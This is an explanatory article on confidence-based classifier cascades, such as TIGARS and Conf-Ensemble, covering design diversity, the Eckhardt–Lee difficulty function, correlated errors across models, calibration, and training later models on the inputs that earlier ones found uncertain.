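# Using classifier confidence to find difficult inputs and pass them to further models

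## Classifiers, redundant models and difficult inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a network session to "clean" or "attack". Most classifiers also output a confidence score, which measures how strongly the input points to a class, and for some inputs the score barely favors one class over another. A confidence-based cascade runs several classifiers in a fixed order. Each one classifies the inputs for which its score is decisive and passes the rest to the next. Developers train the later classifiers on the inputs that the earlier ones passed on.

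Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) described this design for safety-related systems in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, as part of TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on self-driving vehicles. Later researchers tried it on network traffic and images and, in 2025, reworked it for tabular data. The design draws on safety engineers' long-standing practice of running several different programs side by side on one task, and on machine-learning researchers' practice of combining models to raise accuracy. In both, the gain depends on how often the programs or models fail on the same input, which in turn depends on how much difficulty varies from one input to the next.

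### Demands, scores and failures

*Demand* is safety engineers' term for an input on which a system must give an answer. For a program that guards a computer network, each demand is a session, one exchange of traffic between two machines, which the program must classify as clean or an attack. In the TIGARS experiments, a neural network gave every session a *score* between 0 (malicious) and 1 (clean). The *decision boundary* is the score at which the predicted class changes, usually 0.5, so a session with a score of 0.97 counts as clean and one with 0.08 as an attack. A session with 0.52 also counts as clean, although a slightly different network might well have classified it as an attack. In a two-class problem like this, *confidence* is the score's distance from the boundary, which is 0.47 for the first session and 0.02 for the last.

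The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system answers a randomly chosen demand wrongly. After its initial training, the TIGARS network classified 97.7% of 170,603 test sessions correctly, so the estimate is 2.3%, or about 3,900 wrong verdicts. This assumes that each kind of demand comes up as often in the test as it does in use. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that this mix of demands, called the usage distribution, may vary from one user environment to another. The same network would fail more often at a site with more of the traffic it handles badly. The estimate also gives equal weight to missed attacks and false alarms, which the operator probably would not.

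### Why engineers build several versions

Running several copies of a program doesn't protect against a design mistake, because every copy gives the same wrong answer to the same input. Safety engineers guard against such mistakes with *design diversity*, the use of two or more programs for the same task, written by different people or by different methods. In the best-known form, N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, all N run on each input, and a voter takes the majority output. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among the uses of design diversity.

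Two programs can be enough where a safe fallback exists. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system near Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. The danger with such a pair is that both programs make the same mistake on the same input.

Two programs fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If each fails on one demand in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. Much of the case for N-version programming rested on this assumption of independence, which Knight and Leveson tested.

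The researchers had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, write the same Pascal program without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, producing 241 results along the way. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, so that no single set could filter out a shared mistake from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a further million random tests and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

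Of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, six never failed and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that 127 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Shared teaching at one university does not explain the excess, since programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same tests.

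Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision.

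Critics objected that students are not professional developers. Knight and Leveson answered that their most experienced real-time programmer had also made several mistakes in common with others. Bishop points out that the radar program joins many conditions with OR, so a wrong value for one condition affects the result only on inputs where all the others are false. Two programs with unrelated internal errors will then fail on the same inputs, because those inputs expose both errors. Bishop estimates that this effect can raise joint failures by a factor of ten or a hundred, and that the radar problem may be close to a worst case. The tenfold excess of joint failures found in 1986 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere, though the effect itself has held up.

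The finding held up most recently when AI systems wrote the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

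Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the majority was wrong on an average of 131 tests, compared with 387 for a single program. However, more than half of that 387 comes from one very poor program that failed 10,469 tests, and any two sound programs grouped with it would outvote it.

Trained models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking, and this agreement was higher between more accurate models. With only two classes, such as clean and attack, two models that are both wrong always choose the same wrong class.

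### The difficulty function

Knight and Leveson had asked their programmers which parts of the problem gave them the most trouble, and the answers were strikingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) formalized this kind of observation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programs that a development process could produce. For each demand x, the *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from that population fails on x. (Eckhardt and Lee called it the "intensity of coincident errors"; "difficulty" came later.) A value of 0.2 means that one in five programs from the process would fail on x. The same definition applies to classifiers, with trained models in place of programs.

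Suppose that half of all demands are easy and half are hard. No model ever fails on an easy demand, and a randomly drawn model fails on a hard demand with probability 0.2. Two teams each build one model, with no contact between them.

| Kind of demand | Share of demands | One model fails | Both models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Hard | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| All demands | 100% | 10% | 2% |

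Each model fails on 10% of demands. If their failures were independent across all demands, both would fail on 1%, but they both fail on 2%. This happens even though the teams did not communicate and the models fail independently on any given demand. The first model fails only on hard demands, and on those the second fails with probability 0.2 instead of its overall 0.1.

The general result has the same form. Let X be a demand drawn from the usage distribution. One model fails with probability E[θ(X)], the average difficulty, and two independently built models fail together with probability E[θ(X)²]. Independence would give (E[θ(X)])², and the gap between the two is

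E[θ(X)²] − (E[θ(X)])² = Var(θ(X)),

the variance of the difficulty, which is 0.01 in the example. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only when difficulty is the same for practically every demand. Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications. Masking by OR conditions fits the same scheme, since the inputs that expose hidden errors are simply the difficult ones.

Even a small spread of difficulty can greatly increase the number of versions a majority vote needs. In one of their worked examples, which uses invented but plausible numbers, about 99% of demands cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote then needs seventeen versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas it would need only five if the versions failed independently. On any demand that more than half the population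 of programs gets wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The theorem concerns averages over many possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs may still fail on entirely different demands. Teams that deliberately use different methods can also do better than the theorem suggests, because each method has its own difficulty function. Working independently is not enough to achieve this. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, call mistaking independent development for design diversity a common pitfall.

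Researchers with enough programs can measure a demand's difficulty directly by running them all on it and counting the failures. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, using 15,295 human-written solutions to a small arithmetic exercise and 5,000 test cases. On 3,725 of the cases, about 43% of the human-written programs failed. Programs from commercial language models failed on those cases only about 2.5% of the time, so difficulty depends on the development process as well as the demand.

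Almeida and colleagues also measured how much overlapping failures reduce the benefit of redundancy. They took human-written programs that failed on one demand in 10,000 on average and formed pairs that fail only when both members do. The pairs failed 168 times less often than single programs, a large gain but far short of the factor of 10,000 that independent failures would have given.

### Bagging, boosting and cascades

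*Bagging* is one way to build an ensemble, or group, of machine learning models. Developers train several models in parallel, each on a different sample of the training data, and average their outputs. Averaging reduces errors caused by chance features of any one sample. It helps less with a demand that the training process as a whole handles badly, because all the models come from that process and share its difficulty function.

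In *boosting*, developers train the models one after another, focusing each new model on the examples that the earlier ones handled badly. Rosales and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which the misclassified examples are drawn more often when training the next model. All the models then contribute to the answer on every demand.

The models in a *cascade* also have an order, but they run in that order too, and each receives only the demands that earlier models passed on. In the TIGARS version, a model passes on a demand when its score falls within a set range around the decision boundary. The training examples with scores in that range become the next model's training set.

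A cascade therefore needs to identify difficult demands while it is running, before anyone knows the right answer. Conventional software offers little help, because a program returns only its output, and a project with two or three versions cannot estimate difficulty by counting failures, as Almeida and colleagues did with thousands. Bloomfield and colleagues observed that developers of traditional software rarely know how difficult a demand is, whereas a two-class classifier seems to provide this information with every answer, with scores near 0 or 1 for easy sessions and scores in between for difficult ones. However, the score comes from one trained model, while θ(x) describes all the models that the process could have produced.

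## How a score near the decision boundary marks an input as difficult

In the TIGARS experiments, Bloomfield and colleagues counted a network session as difficult if its score fell in an *uncertain band* away from 0 and 1, for example between 0.1 and 0.9. The developer chooses the band's limits, a and b.

Treating a score near the decision boundary as a sign of difficulty assumes that when one network is unsure about a session, similar networks tend to get it wrong. With more than two classes, the method also requires a broader measure of confidence than distance from a single boundary.

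### Measures of confidence

A classifier with several classes usually outputs one score per class, and the scores add up to 1. Developers reduce them to a single number in several ways. The *top probability* is the highest score, and the *margin* is the gap between the highest and the second highest. *Entropy* measures how evenly the scores spread over all the classes:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the score of class i. It is zero when one class has a score of 1 and highest when all classes have the same score, so high entropy means low confidence.

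Suppose that a classifier sorts sessions into clean traffic, port scans and flooding attacks. The measures for three possible outputs are:

| Scores (clean, scan, flood) | Top probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

All three measures rank 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 as the easiest case, but they rank the other two differently. The two are equally difficult by top probability. The near tie between clean and scan is harder by margin, but the case in which all three classes remain plausible is harder by entropy. With only two classes, the measures always give the same ranking. If c is the distance of the score from 0.5, the top probability is 0.5 + c, the margin is 2c, and entropy falls steadily as c grows.

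Another measure is *agreement*, the share of several models that predict the same class. If the three rows came from three models scoring the same session, all three would predict "clean" and agreement would be complete, even though two of them gave that class only 0.50. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) includes a finer version that compares whole sets of scores. It takes the entropy of the models' average scores and subtracts the average of their separate entropies, which gives about 0.2 bits here and would give zero if the models' scores were identical. Agreement comes closest to the difficulty function because it uses more than one model, but all of them have to run on every demand.

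Most systems use the top probability as the confidence score. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives conditions under which no other score would accept more correct answers for the same rate of accepted errors. Networks whose scores don't match their accuracy may fail to meet those conditions.

### Conf-Ensemble's uncertainty score

Conf-Ensemble, a later form of the TIGARS design, has its own measure. Rosales, Popov and Paulitsch (2023), in *Evaluation of Confidence-based Ensembling in Deep Learning Image Classification*, applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They define the uncertainty of an answer with top probability p as

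U = min(p, 1 − p),

and a model passes an image on when U is above a chosen threshold. With two classes, p is never below 0.5, so U is simply 1 − p. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 at the decision boundary, and a threshold of 0.1 reproduces the TIGARS band from 0.1 to 0.9.

With 1,000 classes, p can be as low as 0.001. Consider an image whose most likely class has a probability of only 0.05. The model is nearly undecided, yet U is 0.05, the same as for an image with a top probability of 0.95. Rosales and colleagues interpret a very low p as high confidence that the prediction is wrong, but their run-time rule accepts any prediction with a low U. Their four run-time thresholds therefore have these effects:

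| Threshold for U | Top probabilities passed on | Image with p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | between 0.4 and 0.6 | answer accepted |
| 0.2 | between 0.2 and 0.8 | answer accepted |
| 0.1 | between 0.1 and 0.9 | answer accepted |
| 0.01 | between 0.01 and 0.99 | passed on |

This follows from the definition of U. The harm in practice depends on how many images have such low top probabilities. The same problem affects training, because a threshold of 0.2 excludes every image with p below 0.2 from Model 1's training set, even though Model 0 was least sure about those images. Defining uncertainty as 1 − p for any number of classes would solve the problem, since the image with p = 0.05 would then have an uncertainty of 0.95.

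### What a low score can mean

An input may be difficult because the classes overlap, so that inputs with the same features can have different labels. Suppose that, among sessions with identical recorded features, 70% are attacks and 30% are clean. The best possible classifier gives "attack" a probability of 0.7, and predicting "attack" for these sessions is wrong 30% of the time. Another model that uses the same features can't do better. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this Bayes noise and treat it as irreducible. Only new information, such as an additional measurement, can separate the classes.

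Some medical images seem to be ambiguous in this way. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five designs to identify eight kinds of skin lesion. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images, whereas random errors would have produced between 0 and 3 such images. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then examined 190 difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their diagnoses matched the recorded ones for 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others.

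Wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of this gap. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels. Poor image quality explains part of the gap. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems, and such images were more common in the difficult group. A sharper photograph would probably help more in these cases than another network.

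A score can also be low because the training data contained few similar examples, which leaves the position of the boundary uncertain. A further model can help most in this case, particularly if developers collect more such examples to train it. Rosales and colleagues note that the original Conf-Ensemble approach relied on gathering extra data for later models. A model that is too simple for its task leaves similar room for improvement. When Rabanser and Papernot compared a small network with two larger ones on photographs of objects and cars, the larger networks were better at accepting right answers ahead of wrong ones. However, scarce data doesn't always lower the score, because networks can be highly confident about unfamiliar inputs.

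Wrong labels in the training data are a third cause of scores near the boundary. If someone has labeled an attack session as clean, Model 0 is trained to treat it as clean even though it resembles attacks, and may give it a score in the middle. The labeling mistakes then accumulate in Model 1's training set. Rosales and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of ImageNet's training labels are wrong, or 36,000 of 1.2 million images. If half of these mislabeled images were among the 10% that Model 0 found hardest, they would make up 15% of Model 1's training set. Model 1 would then learn many of the mistakes, which the researchers suspect may have happened in their ImageNet experiment.

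The score alone doesn't show which cause applies, and other measures of difficulty have the same limitation. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) ranks images by how deep in the network the prediction settles, a measure that should be high for both confusing and mislabeled images. Developers can learn more by asking several people to relabel the uncertain examples. If they disagree, the classes probably overlap. If they agree on a label different from the recorded one, the record is probably wrong. If they confirm the recorded label, a better model could probably learn to recognize the example.

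### Whether different models fail on the same inputs

A common measure of how far two classifiers fail on the same inputs, which *LAION-C* (2025) describes, is *error consistency*:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here two classifiers "agree" on an input if both are right or both are wrong. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of inputs by chance, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs. In *LAION-C*, κ between image classifiers and people ranges from 0.15 to 0.45.

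Recent studies consistently find that AI models share errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Across 498 combinations of a dataset and two language models, errors by the two models' probes were positively correlated in every case for one type of probe and in 89% of cases for another. This limits the value of agreement as a measure of confidence. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors.

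In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that answered a legal question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so very few questions were too difficult for every model. Sending a question to another model could therefore help a lot, but only if the system could tell which model to trust.

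Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, came closer to measuring a difficulty function. They trained ten kinds of classifier to identify land cover in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths of light for each pixel, and counted how many failed on each pixel. Of 39,191 test pixels, all ten classifiers were right on 16,394 and wrong on 1,779. As the number of failed classifiers increased, the number of pixels fell to a minimum at six failures, then rose again at nine and ten, so a distinct group of pixels was hard for nearly every classifier.

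When Faghih and colleagues repeated the training with five random starting points, all ten classifiers failed every time on 1,156 of those pixels. In the run with 1,779 shared failures, the classifiers mistook one particular land-cover class for another in 83% of their wrong answers on those pixels. The researchers conclude that the two classes look too similar in the recorded light to tell apart. An eleventh classifier using the same measurements would probably make the same mistake.

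Difficulty is partly a property of the input, but a single model measures it only noisily. When Bloomfield and colleagues retrained their network on twice as much data, its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had classified correctly before. These made up nearly half of the retrained network's roughly 1,700 errors.

Kwok and colleagues measured this noise by training the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and computing several difficulty scores for each image. They averaged each score over five runs and compared the result with an average over five other runs. The median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in the ranking of 50,000. When they split the images into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% were in different halves under the two averages. The scores of difficult images generally varied most from run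 to run. The different scores still correlated well with each other, and a single common factor accounted for most of the variation.

These scores use the right answers or the course of training, neither of which a cascade has for a new input. One confidence value from one run is probably a less reliable guide to difficulty. The models in a cascade may also share more errors than the models in these comparisons, because developers often build them all on the same architecture. In a study of 349 language models, Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than two with different architectures, after adjusting for accuracy and other factors.

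### How well confidence predicts errors

A cascade can work even if the score is an imperfect measure of difficulty, as long as wrong answers usually have lower confidence than right ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

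In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measured how well the top probability predicts errors on ImageNet. On ordinary photographs, the AUROC was 0.88 and 0.87 for two versions of the same network. This means that in about one in eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher top probability. Across sets of altered and unusual images, the average AUROCs for three networks were between 0.83 and 0.85. Some of the wrong answers that score above right ones are *confident errors*. Their scores lie outside the uncertain band, so a cascade would not pass their inputs to a later model.

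The top probability leaves out much of the information in the network. The main network in this study represents each image as 768 numbers before it chooses a class. At any given point, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions have almost no effect on the top probability. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, uses some of the missing information to check how typical an image is of its predicted class. It outperformed nearly all of 19 existing methods but improved only slightly on the top probability. On altered and unusual images, the average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for the main network and from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest of the three networks. CANARY still can't detect an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

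Developers can check whether a classifier's confidence measure misses useful information by training a separate model to predict the classifier's mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot show that if this model predicts the mistakes better than the confidence measure does, a better ranking of the inputs is possible.

Confidence may also predict one kind of error much better than another. *Trustworthy Intrusion Detection* (Pitsiorlas, Arvanitakis and Kountouris, 2024) studied a program that detects network attacks. It treated a session as trustworthy if the program's internal representation of it was close to that of a training example. This distance had a correlation of 0.45 with the size of the program's error overall, 0.57 for false alarms, and only 0.07 for missed attacks. The measure differs from the TIGARS score, so the figures don't carry over directly. But anyone building a cascade for network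 security should test missed attacks separately, since a good overall result may come mostly from false alarms.

How well a confidence score marks difficult inputs also depends on the quality of the model. In *CascadeBERT*, a study of text classification, Li, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured how often a model was less confident about an input it got wrong than about one it got right, which is essentially the AUROC. Classifiers attached to the early layers of a large language model did worse than small, complete models with the same number of layers. A Model 0 that takes little compute can therefore be bad at identifying which demands to pass on.

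Scores on the training data need particular care. In the TIGARS procedure, Model 0 scores the examples it trained on, and these scores determine Model 1's training set. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) compares six difficulty scores on CIFAR-10 and finds that they rank the images similarly. After 180 passes through the data, however, one network's error on its own training images no longer matched the other scores, probably because the network had memorized the images and had almost no error on any of them.

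Li and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the training data into eight parts and judging each part with models trained on the other seven. They repeated this with five random starting points and counted an example as easy only if the model got it right in all five runs. This takes far more computing than one pass with Model 0, but it better estimates how difficult an example would be for a model that hadn't seen it.

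### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right. To measure how far a classifier departs from this, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

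where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 sessions. For 800, its average confidence is 0.98 and its accuracy is 97%, a gap of 0.01. For the other 200, its average confidence is 0.75 and its accuracy is 65%, a gap of 0.10. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028. The neural networks that Faghih and colleagues trained on the same aerial image had expected calibration errors from 0.022 to 0.234.

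Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence scores rank inputs usefully by difficulty. A classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and is right 90% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't separate easy inputs from difficult ones. Another that gives 0.60 to every right answer and 0.55 to every wrong one is poorly calibrated, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

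Confidence scores only need to rank demands correctly if the developer decides in advance what share to pass on. To send the most uncertain 10% to Model 1, the developer sorts a sample of demands by confidence and places the threshold just above the lowest tenth. It doesn't matter whether the confidence at that point is 0.60 or 0.97. With a perfect ranking, a model that is 90% accurate could pass on the 10% of demands it would get wrong and answer the rest correctly.

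Recalibration usually does little to improve the ranking of inputs. Rabanser and Papernot point out that any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores accepts the same inputs, as long as the share accepted stays fixed. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This never changes the order with two classes, but can change it slightly with more. In tests with three networks on images in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly improved the choice of which answers to accept. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most. Methods that replace a range of scores with one value can make the ranking worse, because they create ties between inputs that the original scores could separate.

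Calibration matters much more when the developer fixes the threshold itself. Suppose the developer of a two-class system accepts any answer with a confidence above 0.9, expecting at least 90% of these answers to be right. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If the network is overconfident and its stated odds are the square of the true odds, the true odds at a confidence of 0.9 are only 3 to 1, and the answer is right 75% of the time. To accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, the developer would have to raise the threshold to about 0.988, or stated odds of 81 to 1.

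The same threshold can also mean something different for each model in the cascade. Rosales and colleagues applied one run-time threshold to all the models in an ensemble, although each had trained on different data. A confidence of 0.9 from Model 1 may therefore be more or less reliable than the same value from Model 0, so developers should check each model separately. They should also check the scores near the edges of the uncertain band, since the overall calibration error can be small just because most inputs are easy. In the example of 1,000 sessions, the overall error was only 0.028, but confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.10 among the 200 less certain sessions.

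## Training later models on the cases earlier models found uncertain

In a confidence-based cascade, Model 1 is trained only on the training examples that Model 0 classified with low confidence. Leaving out the easy cases is meant to make Model 1 better at the difficult ones. Researchers had tried this two decades before TIGARS, but detailed results are scarce, and a thorough trial on photographs showed almost no gain.

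### The TIGARS procedure

Bloomfield and colleagues built their cascade in these steps:

1. Train Model 0 on a set T0, which contains half of the available data.
2. Run the trained Model 0 on T0 again and record its score for every demand.
3. Choose the limits a and b of the uncertain band. Demands with scores below a or above b form the easy part of T0, and the rest form the difficult part.
4. Train Model 1 on the difficult part alone.
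5. To add Model 2, score the difficult part with Model 1, split it in the same way, and train Model 2 on whatever Model 1 found difficult.

The split uses only the scores, not the labels. With a band from 0.1 to 0.9, an attack session with a score of 0.3 goes into the difficult part even though Model 0 classified it correctly. An attack session with a score of 0.96 goes into the easy part even though Model 0 classified it as clean. Model 1 therefore trains on many examples that Model 0 classified correctly and on none of its confident errors. This matches how the cascade runs, because a session that Model 0 misclassifies with high confidence never reaches Model 1.

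Because the split needs no labels, developers can also run Model 0 on unlabeled data and pay experts to label only the sessions in the uncertain band. Standard boosting needs labels first because it looks for misclassified examples. ConfBoost, a later method related to the TIGARS design, uses confidence instead, so it also works on entirely unlabeled data (Zoppi and Popov, 2025, *Confidence ensembles*).

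### Conf-Ensemble's notation and the whole-data variant

Conf-Ensemble follows the same procedure, except that Model 0 trains on all the training data instead of half. Rosales and colleagues define the training sets with the uncertainty score U, which is highest when the top probability is 0.5. In slightly simplified notation, let X be the full training set, Iₛ the training set of Model s, and Uₛ(x) the uncertainty of Model s about example x. Then

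I₀ = X,

Iₛ = {x ∈ Iₛ₋₁ : Uₛ₋₁(x) > tₛ} for s = 1, 2, and so on.

Model s trains on the examples in the previous model's training set that the previous model was unsure of. The training threshold tₛ sets how unsure the previous model must be, so a lower threshold includes more examples. A cascade of three models needs two training thresholds. The developer sets the run-time thresholds separately and can still change them after training.

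Since each training set is a part of the one before, the sets keep shrinking. Rosales and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that goes back to the full data every time:

Iₛ = {x ∈ X : Uₛ₋₁(x) > tₛ}.

The two rules are identical for Model 1, because I₀ is already the full training set. They differ from Model 2 onward, as four invented training sessions show. The uncertain band is again 0.1 to 0.9.

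| Session | Model 0's score | Model 1's score | In Model 1's training set | In Model 2's set, original rule | In Model 2's set, whole-data variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | no | no | no |
| B | 0.30 | 0.04 | yes | no | no |
| C | 0.45 | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes |
| D | 0.97 | 0.55 | no | no | yes |

The variant adds session D, which Model 0 classifies with high confidence and Model 1 with low confidence. Model 1's low confidence is expected because it never trained on sessions like D.

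### Earlier designs

At least two groups built classifiers that train on the inputs an earlier classifier declined to answer. Their work predates the paper by Bloomfield and colleagues, who wrote that they knew of no systematic use of confidence as a measure of difficulty.

In *Cascading Classifiers*, Alpaydin and Kaynak (1998) combined a simple rule with a table of exceptions to recognize digits that 44 people had written by hand on forms. The rule was a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values for each of the ten digits and turns the sums into probabilities. They ran the model on validation data, which it had not trained on, and whenever its top probability was below a threshold, they stored the digit and its label in the table. At run time, digits for which the linear model had low confidence went to a nearest-neighbor classifier, which compares a digit with every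 stored exception and uses the labels of the three most similar ones.

With a threshold of 0.99, the table held about 7% as many digits as the training set, and the linear model passed on 18% of the test digits. The nearest-neighbor search therefore made about 0.07 × 0.18, or 1.3%, of the comparisons needed to check every test digit against all 1,934 training digits. Alpaydin and Kaynak report that the small table made the system significantly more accurate than the linear model alone.

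Their second classifier, unlike the first, was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which has no weights to fit and so can work with only about 135 stored digits. A neural network trained from scratch on so few would probably do badly. TIGARS and Conf-Ensemble use neural networks at every stage, so they lack this advantage.

In *MultiStage Cascading of Multiple Classifiers* (2000), Kaynak and Alpaydin extended the design to a longer sequence of increasingly complex classifiers. They compared it with bagging and the boosting method AdaBoost on eight public datasets and concluded that it raises accuracy without a matching rise in complexity and cost. According to Giraud-Carrier's *Combining Base-Learners into Ensembles* (2022), this version keeps all the examples available for training the next classifier but draws the uncertain ones more often.

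*Delegating Classifiers* (Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo, 2004) is the closest forerunner of TIGARS. The first classifier answers the examples it is confident about and "delegates" the others to a second classifier, which trains only on those delegated examples. Longer chains repeat this step. Ferri and colleagues found the method slightly less accurate than bagging and boosting. They saw its main advantages as training each classifier on fewer examples than the last and taking every answer from a single classifier, which makes the answer easier to explain.

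Delegating also differs from TIGARS in how the developer sets the threshold. As Giraud-Carrier describes it, the developer decides what share of the examples a classifier should keep, say 90%, and the threshold is the highest confidence at which it still keeps that many. The developer can also set the share separately for each class, which protects rare classes, since a single threshold might delegate nearly all the examples of one class and none of another. The fixed TIGARS band doesn't let the developer control the size or class mix of the difficult part.

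The idea of training on examples that earlier models declined is therefore older than TIGARS. Bloomfield and colleagues added the link to the difficulty function and an argument for using chains of models trained this way in safety-related systems.

### Shrinking training sets

Suppose that each model is unsure of 10% of the examples it trained on. With ImageNet's 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, the original rule gives these training sets:

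| Model | Training images | Average per class |
|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 1,200,000 | 1,200 |
| Model 1 | 120,000 | 120 |
| Model 2 | 12,000 | 12 |
| Model 3 | 1,200 | 1.2 |

If Model 0 trained on only half the data, as in TIGARS, every figure would halve. The averages also hide differences between classes, as some are so much easier than others that they would almost vanish from the later sets.

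Later models add little computation to training because their training sets are small. The first three models together train on 1,332,000 images per pass, 11% more than Model 0 alone. But Model 1 usually has the same architecture as Model 0, so it has to fit the same number of weights with a tenth of the images, and those images are the hardest to learn from.

The original Conf-Ensemble plan was to make up the shortfall with new data. At the same 10% rate, bringing Model 1's training set back up to 1.2 million images would mean running Model 0 on another 10.8 million. For Model 2, where only one image in a hundred qualifies, it would take almost 119 million. Only the images that pass the filter need labels, which reduces the labelling cost, but all of them have to be collected. A company with a fleet of camera cars could perhaps collect that many, but a hospital with a few thousand scans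 of a rare disease could not.

### Wrong labels in the difficult part

Wrong labels become more common with each split if the models tend to be unsure about mislabeled examples. In the earlier ImageNet example, half of the mislabeled images landed in the hardest tenth, where they made up 18,000 of the 120,000 images (15%) used to train Model 1. If half of those land in the hardest tenth of Model 1's training set, 9,000 of the 12,000 images used to train Model 2 (75%) are mislabeled.

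The pattern can't continue in this form because Model 3's training set would hold only 1,200 images, and 4,500 mislabeled ones would qualify. Real models also wouldn't sort the errors so efficiently. Still, the example shows how an error rate that hardly affects Model 0 can ruin a model two steps later.

Not every mislabeled example ends up in the difficult part. If an attack session is labeled "clean" but looks just like thousands of correctly labeled attacks, Model 0 may give it a score near 0. Or Model 0 may have memorized the wrong label and give the session a score near 1. In both cases, the split treats the session as easy and removes it. The mislabeled examples that remain have scores in between and tend to be unusual or ambiguous. Developers with a limited budget for checking labels should probably spend it on the difficult part.

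### Scores on examples the model has already seen

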